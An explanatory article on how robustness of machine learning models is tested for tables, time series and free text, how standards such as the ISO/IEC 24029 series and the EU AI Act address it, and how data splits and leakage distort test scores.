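# Robustness testing of models for tables, time series and text, and why standards treat them differently

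## Robustness and the three kinds of data

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Developers train it on past cases, check it on cases they held back, and deploy it if it scores well enough. That score measures performance only under the conditions of the check. Once the model is in use, customers mistype things, sensors fail, prices change, and a few people deliberately feed it misleading inputs. Robustness is a model's ability to keep an agreed level of performance under stated changes to its inputs or conditions. A robustness test makes such changes, or finds data in which they have already happened, and measures the result.

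The right test depends on the data. A hypothetical telephone company runs three models. The first predicts which customers will cancel, using a table with a row for each customer (contract type, months with the company, monthly bill, total charges, calls to the help desk). The second forecasts the next day's load from the hourly log of network traffic. The third reads customers' free-text complaints and sends each to a department. Spelling mistakes are a daily problem for the third model, but they are irrelevant to the second because the traffic log contains no spelling.

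### The four parts of a robustness claim

*Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft standard from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". Nobody can test a model under every circumstance, so a testable claim needs four parts: what must stay stable, under which change, within which domain, and by how much it may vary.

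Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, call the first two parts "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The "of what" is a performance measure, chosen according to which mistakes matter most. In their example of a video filter for children, precision matters most because nearly everything the filter lets through should be harmless, even if it also hides some acceptable videos. A shoplifting detector may instead need high recall, so that it catches most thieves, even if it raises some false alarms. The telephone company has to make the same choice for its cancellation model. If it plans to offer a costly discount to everyone the model flags, it will care about precision, and a test that measured only recall would not show whether precision had fallen.

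Even similar models can be tested for robustness to different things. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of image classifiers that detect disease using the same general type of neural network. In the kidney cancer study, researchers attacked the model with misleading images generated by six methods. In the tuberculosis study, they trained the model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both teams measured how well the model told the classes apart before and after the change, but because the changes were different, one result can't be substituted for the other.

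The intended domain of use is the documented range of inputs and conditions for which a model is meant to work. ISO/IEC gives the example of a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Background chatter and cheap microphones are within its domain, so errors they cause count as failures at the intended task. A developer may still want to test the recogniser on Austrian German, but that is outside the domain, so poor results would not count as such failures.

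That leaves the amount. *The Relativity of AGI* gives a formula with two allowances in it:

P(performance on the changed task ≥ performance on the original task − ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the loss allowed on a single case, and δ is the share of cases allowed to exceed it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) correctly concludes that a robustness claim is incomplete if it leaves out the population of tasks or the family of changes. The paper also offers a theorem that one harmful change in the family makes the claim false, but the proof works only when δ is zero. If a claim allows excess losses on 5 per cent of cases, a change that causes them on 1 per cent does not make it false.

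It is hard to avoid allowing some answers to change, and *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) gives a proof that shows why. Suppose a model is robust in the strict sense that it gives the same answer to any two inputs within some fixed distance of each other. Suppose also that any two realistic inputs are connected by a chain of realistic inputs, each within that distance of the next. If one input gets the answer "yes", the next input in the chain must also get "yes", and so on, so the model answers "yes" to every realistic input. One can doubt that such chains always exist, and Hornischer's main theorem replaces them with more abstract principles. But any useful model has borderline cases, and a tester has to decide how many of them may change answer. Hornischer considers a probabilistic notion of robustness a promising solution.

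### Damage, shift and attack

Testers imitate trouble with perturbations, which are specified changes to a model's input. The suitable perturbations depend on the kind of trouble.

Accidental damage spoils individual inputs, and nobody intends it. A customer on a bus types "biling" for "billing".

Distribution shift is a difference between the population a model was trained on and the one it is used on. It can occur even when every input is free of errors. If the telephone company buys a rival whose customers mostly prepay, the cancellation model may do badly on their records because prepaid customers leave for other reasons. A change in the proportions of familiar groups is also a shift. ISO/IEC gives the example of a speech recogniser meant for equal numbers of men and women that ends up with 80 per cent men. If it handles one group better than the other, its average score changes.

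An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose to make a model err. A common example is a spam message that the sender rewrites until it gets past the filter. The American standards institute NIST (2025) traces adversarial examples against spam filters to research from 2004, well before the better-known attacks on image classifiers.

Tamponi and colleagues follow the common practice of grouping noise and shift as "natural" changes, separate from adversarial ones. It also helps testers to separate noise from shift. Noise is easy to simulate by, for example, adding typing errors to a clean complaint, but shift can mean a different set of customers, and editing existing customer rows one at a time is a poor way to find out how those customers behave.

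The line between accident and attack is less clear than the definitions suggest. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring an image. A blurred logo could also be an accident, but attackers keep the changes that fool the detector, so a good average score under random damage is weak evidence that a model resists attack.

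Not every model needs every robustness test. Tamponi and colleagues point out that attacks matter a great deal for self-driving cars and perhaps not at all for an epidemiologist's model of how a virus will spread. The company's traffic forecaster is more like the epidemiologist's model. The complaint sorter is more exposed to attack, because a customer who learns which words send a complaint to the fastest desk has a reason to use them.

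### Two questions about data

In structured data, fields have fixed meanings, so a table column or a sensor log channel means the same thing in every record. Unstructured data has no such fields. In *Structured vs. unstructured data*, Jonker and Gomstyn give names and phone numbers as examples of structured data, and audio files and web pages as examples of unstructured data. Plenty of real data lies in between. A complaint, for example, usually arrives with a date and an account number attached to the free text. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Big data — Overview and vocabulary* (2019) calls this "partially structured data".

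Examples are independent if, once the general population is known, no example carries information about another's outcome. Hourly traffic readings are not independent, because the traffic at nine in the evening reveals a lot about the traffic at ten, whereas one customer's cancellation normally reveals little about whether a stranger in another city will cancel.

| Data | Fields with fixed meanings? | Independent examples? | At the telephone company |
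|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Yes | Usually | Customer rows, to predict cancellations |
| Time series | Yes | No | Hourly traffic, to forecast load |
| Free text | No | Usually, from one document to the next | Complaints, to sort by department |

A time series consists of measurements in time order, where each value usually depends on earlier ones. It is structured data, and people often class it with tables because both fit in a spreadsheet. But shuffling the hours of the traffic log removes the daily rhythm that the forecaster relies on, while shuffling the customer rows doesn't affect the cancellation model. A test that suits the customer table can therefore be badly wrong for the log.

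The entries marked "usually" are defaults that a tester has to check. Two people in one household may share a contract and cancel on the same day. A single mast failure can produce hundreds of complaints in nearly the same words.

The possible perturbations depend on whether the data has fixed fields. If it does, a tester can specify realistic changes, such as a bill within a certain range or a contract type from the official list. Text has no such list. NIST notes that image data is continuous, so an attacker can change it by tiny amounts, while text is discrete and a changed text still has to respect the meaning. Testers therefore change characters, words or whole sentences, as Tamponi and colleagues describe. What counts as similar also varies. According to Hornischer, two images are similar if their pixel values are close, two prompts for a language model are similar if they are synonymous,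 and two records used in an automated decision about a person might count as similar if they differ only in a protected attribute such as gender.

### What independence allows

The answer to the question about examples determines how a tester may split the data and how far to trust the score. Most methods of checking a model assume that the data is independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every example comes from the same population. The lecture notes *From Gaussian processes to feature learning* (2026) illustrate both conditions with a collection of cat and dog pictures, which is no longer identically distributed if it includes a toad and no longer independent if a picture is repeated.

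The assumption allows a developer to set aside a random part of the data and use the model's score on it to estimate the score on future cases from the same population. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting data into training and test sets the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. The assumption also allows the developer to calculate the margin of error. If a model gets a share p of n independent cases right, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), so quadrupling the number of cases halves the standard error.

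Dependence leaves fewer real observations than the data appears to hold. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) discusses tests for language models in which several questions concern the same passage. If the answers within a passage always stand or fall together, each passage counts as one observation, however many questions come with it. For outcomes in time order, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses a correction called the design effect:

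DEFF = 1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρₖ

where ρₖ is the correlation between outcomes k steps apart. Dividing n by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. The paper computed it, with k running from 1 to 10, for 19 combinations of AI agent and test condition. The largest value was 1.15, which makes the reported margins of error too narrow by about 7 per cent. Independence was a fair approximation there, and the paper had checked it.

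The design effect could easily be much larger for an hourly forecaster. In a hypothetical example, errors one hour apart have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation is multiplied by 0.9 with each further hour. Summed over all lags, the design effect is about 19, so a thousand hourly errors provide about as much information about the average error as 53 independent ones.

Corrections of this sort don't help when the data are not identically distributed. If the population has changed, the old score estimates performance on the company's previous customers. Collecting more of the old data makes that estimate more precise but doesn't make it apply to current customers. Many robustness tests deliberately break the assumption of identical distribution, but they still need independent observations, or a correction for dependence, to give a margin of error.

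How much harm a broken i.i.d. assumption does is disputed. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that older kinds of model often met data that was not i.i.d. with only modest harm, but that for generative models the assumption is "broken beyond repair". Its reasons are that good test questions for a generative model should not resemble its training material, and that each reply in a conversation depends on earlier replies. The second reason does not apply to the complaint sorter, which handles each complaint separately and chooses from a fixed list of departments. But if the company built the sorter on a large language model, any public complaints in the test set may already have been in that model's training text. Among older models, "modest" seems to understate the harm to an hourly forecaster.

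### Performance drop and failure rate

Testers report the result of a robustness test in two basic ways, as a performance drop or as a failure rate. The performance drop is the model's score under normal conditions minus its score under changed conditions. The traffic forecaster is scored by its error, so its drop is the error under changed conditions minus the error under normal conditions. The failure rate is the share of test cases in which the model fails to meet a stated expectation, for example that a typing error should not send a complaint to a different department.

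Performance drop and failure rate can give different results. Suppose a text model sorts 90 of 100 messages correctly. After a tester adds typing errors, it still sorts 90 correctly, but five messages have gone from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. The performance drop is zero, but the failure rate is 10 per cent if the model's answers are expected to stay the same. A model that sends every message to the billing department never changes its answer, so its failure rate is zero even though it is useless. Testers therefore need an ordinary performance score alongside the failure rate.

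*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues more generally that accuracy and similar scores lack a theoretical justification as measures of robustness under shift, and proposes a different measure. Accuracy can hide changes such as the ten messages that changed department. Its advantage is that the company can convert it into a number of misdirected complaints.

To measure a performance drop, a tester can use two separate datasets, one from normal conditions and one from changed conditions. The sets may differ in size and source, but both normally need correct answers attached. Minimal pairs are better suited to measuring a failure rate. Each pair consists of two inputs that differ only in the property being tested, such as a complaint with and without a typing error. If the test specifies only how the output should respond to the change, the tester can compare the two outputs without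 knowing the correct answer. ISO/IEC presents these pairings of measurement and data as common practice, but a tester can also compute a performance drop from minimal pairs.

Minimal pairs give the cleaner result because only one thing changes between the two inputs. If the sorter instead does worse on complaints from the countryside than on complaints from the city, the cause might be a difference in dialect, length or subject. But to make a pair, the tester must understand the change well enough to produce it, and for many shifts nobody does. The company can make a pair by blanking out three hours of its traffic log and seeing how the forecast changes. It cannot observe the same week with and without a competitor's price cut, so it has to compare separate weeks that also differ in other ways.

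## What robustness standards say about each kind of data

Standards cover some of the choices a tester makes. A standard sets out an agreed way of doing something, and following it is voluntary unless a law, regulator or customer requires it. Most international standards on AI come from SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC. Its technical reports only give information, while its International Standards can also contain requirements, marked by the word "shall", which an organisation must meet if it claims to follow the standard.

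SC 42's main work on robustness is the 24029 series, which deals only with neural networks. These are models made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the total on, often after a further step such as replacing negative totals with zero.

### From an overview to formal proof

The series opened in 2021 with an overview, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1. The report groups the ways of assessing a neural network into statistical, formal and empirical methods. With a statistical method, a tester runs the network on data and calculates a score. A formal method is a mathematical proof about the network, and an empirical method relies on trials and on people's judgement of the results. An annex describes perturbations that testers can apply, and many of its worked examples are for images, so the series covered images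 from the start. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, adopted the report in December 2023 as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2023*. A company can use methods from the report but can't claim to comply with it, because a technical report sets no requirements.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, on formal methods, followed in 2023 as a full International Standard. A formal method shows that a network behaves as specified for every input in some region, including untested ones. Suppose a tiny network predicts whether a customer will stay, using two rescaled numbers, x for months with the company and y for calls to the help desk. It computes h = max(0, 2x − y), then a score of 3h − 1, and predicts "stay" if the score is above zero. One customer has x = 1.0 and y = 0.5, and either number may be wrong by up to 0.1. Then 2x − y must lie between 1.2 and 1.8, and the score between 2.6 and 4.4, so no error of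 that size can change the prediction.

Real networks have far more units, and bounds calculated this way get looser with every layer, so the method may fail to prove something true. A proof also covers only the region the tester specified. This region is easy to specify for a customer record or the brightness of a pixel, but harder for the text of a complaint, because no range of numbers runs from "billing" to "refund". Proofs about text have to cover a list of permitted substitutions instead, or distances in the model's numerical representation of words.

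A robustness proof holds for every change in the region, whether it comes from an attacker or a faulty meter. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) is therefore too narrow in describing the formal-methods standard as a way to evaluate robustness against adversarial attacks.

*Industrial AI Robustness Card* (2025), a paper on time series, makes the more serious complaint that formal verification and worst-case guarantees are not broadly applicable to typical industrial uses. It offers a lightweight protocol of empirical tests instead. The telephone company's traffic forecaster shows why one might agree. A proof that the forecast barely moves when every reading is off by 1 per cent is useful if the meters are noisy. But traffic forecasts usually fail because of events like a new tariff, a football final or a three-hour mast outage, and somebody would have to describe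 each of these as a mathematical region before proving anything about it.

### The draft on statistical methods

The German speech recogniser in the previous section comes from the newest document in the series, ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical methods. ISO (2025) issued it as a draft for comment in December 2025. By June 2026, ISO listed the voting as closed and the document as still under development. Until it is published, the text can change and nobody may refer to it as an International Standard.

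Much of the draft sets out what an organisation must do at each stage of a model's life. At the start of a project, the organisation has to specify and document the perturbations that the model should withstand. During development, it describes the data by attributes such as the normal range of each value, the available categories, and how much is missing. During validation, testers measure the effect of each perturbation separately where they can, then test meaningful combinations. Once the model is in use, they regularly collect fresh data and check it against the same thresholds, more often where the risks are higher. If the model keeps learning, they have to test it on both the old data and the new. For the telephone company, that would show whether learning about prepaid customers had made the cancellation model perform worse on customers with contracts.

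The draft also covers a change of hardware rather than data. When engineers move a network to other hardware, it may have to calculate with fewer digits, and testers should check that the rounding has not pushed the network past a threshold.

An organisation could carry out all of these duties for a table, a traffic log or a set of complaints. ISO names text, speech, images, time series and tabular data in its introduction, but its examples cover them unevenly, and the most usable ones are for text. A tester can swap neighbouring characters to imitate typing errors, or add random web addresses to the end of social media posts, and see whether the output changes. For a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, the tester can add a positive phrase at the end and check that the model's confidence in "positive" does not fall by more than a set amount. The examples for images are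 changes in lighting, weather and rotation; those for speech are accents and background noise; and those for time series are power line noise in heart recordings and the gradual decay of sensors.

There is no example for tables. The advice to record ranges and categories helps, but a tester of the cancellation model has to work out without guidance that a higher monthly bill also affects the total charges, and that changing one without the other may produce a record that no real customer could have.

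The treatment of time series has a deeper gap. ISO distinguishes several properties that a tester may want to check:

- Stability means that the output does not change under a given perturbation.
- Sensitivity concerns whether the output, or the model's confidence, stays within a set distance.
- Relevance concerns which parts of the input influenced the output, and whether a person finds that acceptable.
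- Reachability applies to an AI agent that acts on its surroundings, and concerns whether a series of its actions can lead to particular states, such as a collision.

For stability and sensitivity, the draft treats each input in the dataset as independent. It considers sequences only for reachability, where the model's output affects what happens next. The traffic forecaster fits neither case, because its inputs depend on one another but its forecasts don't affect what happens next. A tester who applies the stability rules to each hour separately will overstate how much evidence the hourly errors provide. The draft's ways of dividing data for cross-validation don't help either, since none specifies that the test data should come after the training data.

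For text, one short recommendation does address dependence. The content of test sets should be semantically independent of the training data, as far as is reasonably practical. If one mast failure produced 300 nearly identical complaints, the company should not train the sorter on half of them and test it on the rest. Because this is a recommendation, a company could ignore it and still claim to follow the standard.

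### Models that are not neural networks

The cancellation model may well not be a neural network, because many companies prefer tree-based models for tables. A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of questions, such as whether the customer joined less than a year ago and whether the monthly bill is above €50. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees combine the predictions of many trees. A company that uses a tree-based model cannot claim to follow any part of the 24029 series, because the series covers only neural networks.

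Most of the statistical draft would work for trees anyway. A tester needs only the model's inputs and outputs to measure a performance drop or a failure rate, or to estimate how likely a random perturbation is to make the model violate a requirement. A tester can run thousands of altered customer records through a random forest as easily as through a neural network.

Other methods don't carry over to trees. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units of a network and measures how much the output varies, but a tree has no such units. The draft also suggests attacks such as the Fast Gradient Sign Method and Projected Gradient Descent, which use the slope of the model's error to find a small but harmful change to the input. A tree has no useful slope because its prediction stays flat between thresholds and then jumps. Raising a bill from €20 to €49 may have no effect, while raising it from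 €49.99 to €50.01 changes the answer. A tester who relied on slopes would find nothing to exploit and might wrongly conclude that the model resists attack.

Formal proof is easier for a single tree than for a network, because a tree divides all possible customers into a finite number of boxes and a tester can check each one. It takes far more computation when a model combines hundreds of trees. SC 42 had no mathematical need to limit its standards to neural networks, and the limit is a particular problem for tables, where the excluded models are most common. A tester of a tree-based model should use the measures that need only inputs and outputs, state that they come from standards for neural networks, and choose an attack that searches around the trees' thresholds.

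### Documents for one task or one kind of data

SC 42 defined the scope of its series by type of model, while other committees have defined theirs by type of data or by task. Agarwal and Nene report that IEEE 3129-2023, from the engineering association IEEE, contains procedures for testing the robustness of image recognition services. This image standard was complete about two years before SC 42 issued its general draft on statistical methods.

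ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification from 2022, covers how to measure the performance of a classifier, a model that assigns each case to a category. It does not cover perturbations, but robustness testers need something like it to calculate a performance drop. The statistical draft refers testers to it for classification, regression (predicting a number), clustering (grouping similar cases) and recommendation. The 2022 edition has only classification in its title, and the longer list matches the title of a planned new edition. The published edition is enough for the cancellation model and the complaint sorter, which are both classifiers. The traffic forecaster predicts a number, so the company has to find an error measure elsewhere or wait for the new edition.

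For language, the draft refers to ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating natural language processing systems. In December 2025 that was still an "approved work item", meaning that a committee had accepted the project but not yet developed a draft for voting. CEN and CENELEC, which are preparing standards for the EU's AI Act, are involved in the language work and have a separate European project on computer vision. The stated subject of both projects is accurate systems. They should help testers decide what counts as a good score for a translation or a detected pedestrian, but testers will still need a source of realistically damaged data.

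| Document | Status | Models or systems | Data | How concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Published 2021, information only | Neural networks | Many worked examples for images | A menu of methods and perturbations |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published 2023 | Neural networks | Any data for which a tester can define a region of inputs | Properties to prove and methods of proof |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft, voting closed by June 2026 | Neural networks | Names text, speech, images, time series and tables | Methods and examples, with thresholds left to the organisation |
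| IEEE 3129 | Published 2023 | Image recognition services | Images | Test procedures |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Published 2022 | Classifiers | Not tied to one kind | Performance measures, no perturbations |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Approved project in December 2025 | Language systems | Text | Intended for performance evaluation |

### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act makes robustness a legal requirement for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. These systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Backup systems and fail-safe plans are acceptable ways to achieve this. A separate paragraph on security covers attacks,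 including adversarial examples.

The Article sets no numerical threshold and specifies no test, and it does not distinguish between tables, time series and text, or between types of model. A bank that scores borrowers with gradient-boosted trees has the same duty as one that uses a neural network, although the 24029 series covers only the neural network. At the telephone company, the traffic forecaster is the most likely of the three models to count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure. A forecast used only to decide how many cables to buy would not qualify.

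European lawmakers left the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the European Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. For robustness, the main candidate is the draft European standard prEN 18229-2, *AI Trustworthiness Framework — Part 2: Accuracy and Robustness*. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, expects in its *Robustness guideline* that this will become the foundational standard for assessing accuracy and robustness once it is formally adopted. Because the standard is meant to serve all of Article 15, it has to work for tree-based models too.

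AESIA's guide offers providers practical recommendations in line with the Act until harmonised standards are available. Following them does not give providers the legal presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would. AESIA wrote the guide before the EU approved the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, and planned to update it afterwards.

That amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to uses on the Act's own list, such as recruitment and credit, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. A bank that starts building a credit model now will probably have to make its main design choices before it knows which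 robustness standard will count.

### India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), a technical body under the Department of Telecommunications, explicitly limits its fairness standard to one kind of data. TEC released the standard, TEC 57050:2023, in July 2023. It sets out how to assess and rate whether an AI system treats people equally. An assessor examines the risk of bias, sets thresholds for the chosen measures, and then tests the system in different scenarios. A company can certify its own system or ask an outside auditor to do so.

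The standard covers tables, and TEC intends to extend it to other data later, according to News18's *AI Systems Can Now be Rated, Assessed for Fairness Via Standard Framework*. The article's reason is that the procedure for finding bias may differ between types of data. In text, for instance, bias can enter through the way a computer represents the words. Starting with tables is reasonable, because if a customer table has a column for gender, an assessor can compare the model's error rates for men and women in minutes. With a written complaint, the assessor would first have to decide which features of the writing might indicate the customer's gender.

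*Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025) notes that TEC's standard focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labelled with the correct answers. The paper proposes extending the standard to more kinds of data and model.

TEC's work on robustness began later. In May 2024 Niraj Verma, a senior official in the telecommunications department, told a meeting in Geneva that TEC was drafting a standard for assessing and rating the robustness of AI systems, according to Orissa Diary's *India participates in ITU’s WSIS+20 Forum High-Level Event*. By late 2024 TEC had opened a consultation, with comments due by 15 December. *MeitY and DoT working on projects for fair AI development* describes the proposal as voluntary standards for AI in telecom networks and digital infrastructure. Neither account lists the types of data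 the robustness standard would cover or mentions a plan to leave images or speech for later. The fairness standard is restricted to tables, but it would be a guess to assume that the same restriction, or the same reasons, apply to robustness.

Indian operators may soon have a stronger reason to want a robustness standard. India's telecom regulator, TRAI, has drafted guidelines under which operators would assess new AI systems for accuracy, robustness, fairness, explainability and resilience to changes in the model's behaviour. According to Barik's *Why India wants telecom operators to report critical AI cybersecurity incidents*, operators would class each system as high, medium or low risk, depending on its importance to the network, to finances and to consumers. They would also be responsible for AI they buy from other firms. TRAI opened the draft to public comment until 27 November 2026.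 If the telephone company were in India and the guidelines took effect as drafted, it would have to assess both new cancellation models and new traffic forecasters, and would need methods for each.

Besides TEC, the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) is also a source of such methods in India. It lists the overview, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, as an Indian Standard (BIS, 2026), and in January 2024 it asked for approval to adopt the formal-methods standard (BIS, 2024). India's national catalogue therefore already contains worked perturbations for images, whatever TEC decides to cover.

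### General or specific standards

It is disputed whether documents this broad give testers enough guidance, and Tamponi and colleagues argue that they don't. The AI Act imposes the same general duties on high-risk systems of every kind and leaves the technical guidance to standards, but the planned standards are nearly as general as the Act. They require a system to be robust without specifying what it must be robust to or how the provider can show that it is. According to the paper, which perturbations matter and which tests and measures fit depend on the use, the data and the model. In its 2023 request to the standards bodies, the Commission recognised that providers need at least a range of technical options to choose from. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that the planned standards do not yet provide one.

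The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, argues for a small number of general standards in its 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. Because the Act's requirements apply across sectors, it says, the standards that support them should too, with more specific documents where a sector needs them. It also calls for standards that are clear and prescriptive, so the disagreement is about whether a document can be both general and prescriptive.

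The statistical draft leaves testers too much freedom with time series. Suppose two testers assess the telephone company's traffic forecaster. One adds random noise to each hourly reading and uses randomly chosen hours as test data. The other removes three-hour stretches and tests only on months after the training period. Both could document and justify their choices as the draft requires, and set their own thresholds. The first would probably report a robust model and the second might not, so the company could choose the tester it preferred. On time series, then, Tamponi and colleagues are right. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* similarly argues, from the industrial side, that regulators and standards bodies have set high-level obligations without a concrete protocol for typical time series.

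Specific standards also have drawbacks. A narrow scope leaves things out, as with the tree-based models. Real systems often mix types of data. The complaint sorter might use the customer's account history along with the text, and a company with separate standards for tables and text would have to work out which one covers a mismatch between the history and the text. Specific standards become outdated sooner because they name particular attacks and tools.

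Tamponi and colleagues address most of this by proposing general standards for principles and terms, domain-specific standards beneath them to identify risks and suitable practices, and a repository where providers can add new methods and report what they have learned. Agarwal and Nene also propose layers, running from laws through standards, assessment procedures and tools to certification. Each layer is more detailed than the one above, but the layers narrow by topic, such as fairness, rather than by type of data. A tester could therefore follow them through to robustness certification without finding guidance on whether to shuffle the hours of a traffic log.

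A general standard could supply some of the missing detail without a separate standard for each domain. It could require every tester to state whether the examples are independent, and to test on later data if they form a time series. That rule would cover heart monitors, factory sensors and traffic logs. The standard could also require any altered table row to obey the rules that real rows obey. Realistic perturbations are much harder to specify in general terms because they depend on knowledge of the domain. For example, someone who knows telephone networks has to tell the tester how long a mast usually stays down.

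## Dividing the data before the test

Before robustness testing, the developer has to decide which data the model may learn from. Developers usually divide the data into three parts: a training set to fit the model, a validation set to choose between versions of it, and a test set held back for the final score. Leakage occurs when training includes information that would not be available in real use or that also appears in the test set. It raises the score without improving the model.

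Leakage can make a fragile model pass a robustness test. Suppose the telephone company's cancellation model has memorised many of its customers, and the same customers appear in the test set. A tester changes each monthly bill by a few euros, but most customers' other details still match what the model memorised. Memorisation therefore inflates the score both before and after the change, and the drop is small. The model might still do badly on customers who weren't in its training data.

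The right split depends on how people will use the model. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a large collection of test problems for tables, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who have the same table of transactions. Alice looks for fraud among past transactions so that investigators can follow it up. She can split the table at random, because the cases she will score come from the same historical pool as her training data. A time-ordered split would underrate her model. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he has to train on earlier transactions and test on later ones, because a random split would overstate how well his model will perform.

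### Customers who appear more than once

A random split suits the cancellation model if every row is a different customer and the population is stable. If the table is small or the outcome is rare, the share of cancellations can differ by chance between the parts. If 3 per cent of customers cancel, a random test set of 500 will contain 15 cancellations on average, but it could easily contain 8 or 22. A stratified split keeps the share the same in each part.

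Testers can also use k-fold cross-validation. They divide the data into k parts, train on all but one, test on the remaining part, and repeat until each part has been the test set. In a small example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), single splits gave accuracies from 77.8 to 94.4 per cent. Repeated stratified five-fold validation cut the variation from ±5.3 to ±1.2 points, although it could not add new cases.

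Many companies store one row per customer per month. A customer who stays all year then has twelve rows with the same postcode, contract and outcome. If a random split puts nine of them in the training set and three in the test set, the model can get those three right by matching them to the customer's training rows. A grouped split prevents this by keeping all of a customer's rows in the same set.

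How the data is split can make a large difference to measured accuracy. In one controlled case in *Model validation in machine learning*, with many measurements from each person, accuracy fell from 97.0 to 71.0 per cent when every test person was new to the model. In another, with data from both eyes of each patient, accuracy fell from 95.0 to 81.5 per cent when both eyes had to be in the same set, either training or test. A company's own scores may not fall by as much, but it can measure the drop by testing with both splits.

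Grouping by customer is sometimes wrong, even when customers repeat. When the company scores its existing customers each month, it already has their earlier rows. A customer's January row can therefore properly be used to help predict March, and a grouped split would make the model look worse than it is. But if the company wants to claim that the model works for the customers of a rival it has just bought, it needs to test on customers the model has never seen.

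The split can also affect which type of model looks best. *Beyond IID* compared 11 models on 142 datasets, each split randomly, by group or by time to match how the data would be used. Models pretrained on many other tables did well on datasets of up to 100,000 rows, but tree-based models and ordinary neural networks beat them on grouped data. A company that chose a model from a ranking based only on random splits could pick the wrong type.

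### Time order in tables

Even if the rows of a table are independent, the population may change over time. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024), in *TabReD*, examined 100 datasets commonly used to compare models for tables. They judged that 53 might contain drift over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed for a time-ordered split. Eleven had leaks. One of these is used to predict whether Australian electricity prices will rise or fall. Under a random split, a model that looks up similar training rows can reach almost 100 per cent accuracy, presumably because it finds rows from nearly the same moment.

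The team then built a benchmark of eight industrial datasets with timestamps, for tasks such as predicting loan defaults and grocery delivery times. To isolate the effect of the split, they made three time-ordered splits of each dataset and three random ones of the same sizes. They tested four models: XGBoost, which uses gradient-boosted trees; a plain neural network; a neural network with a richer encoding of numbers; and TabR, which looks up similar training rows. They averaged the results over the three splits and 15 random starting points.

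XGBoost's lead over the neural networks shrank on six of the eight datasets when the test data came later in time than the training data. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that trees may exploit time-based leakage in random splits, but they did not test this. TabR also looked stronger under random splits, where it beat the plain network on two datasets and XGBoost on a weather dataset. XGBoost still ranked ahead of these networks in the main comparison, which used only time-ordered splits. Its average rank was 2.9, against 3.8 for the network with the richer encoding, 5.0 for the plain network and 6.0 for TabR.

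Time order matters less when the data has changed little over time. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured leakage by its effect on AUC, the chance that a model gives a random customer who cancelled a higher score than a random customer who stayed. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, random splits inflated AUC by 0.023 on average. On datasets without real drift, the effect was close to zero. A company that doesn't know whether its customers are changing therefore has good reason to split by time.

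*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025), a follow-up to the TabReD study, complicates the advice, but only for the validation set. Cai and Ye kept the test period later than the rest of the data and changed how they divided the earlier data. The original study had used the most recent of that earlier data for validation, so the models never trained on it. Choosing the validation rows at random instead improved performance by an average of 2.17 per cent across 11 types of model, but raised the standard deviation of the results by 154 per cent. Training on the newest data and validating on older data gave the same improvement and raised the standard deviation by only 17 per cent. These results do not justify a random test set, because Cai and Ye measured every improvement on later data.

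### Leaks after a correct split

A developer who splits the data correctly can still cause leakage by looking at the test score too often. In another case in *Model validation in machine learning*, a developer used the same test set to make 50 choices and reached 92.0 per cent accuracy on it, but the model scored 86.0 per cent on untouched data. Roth also found, across 2,047 tables, that using the test score to choose between model settings inflated AUC by 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of ten random starting points inflated it by 0.045.

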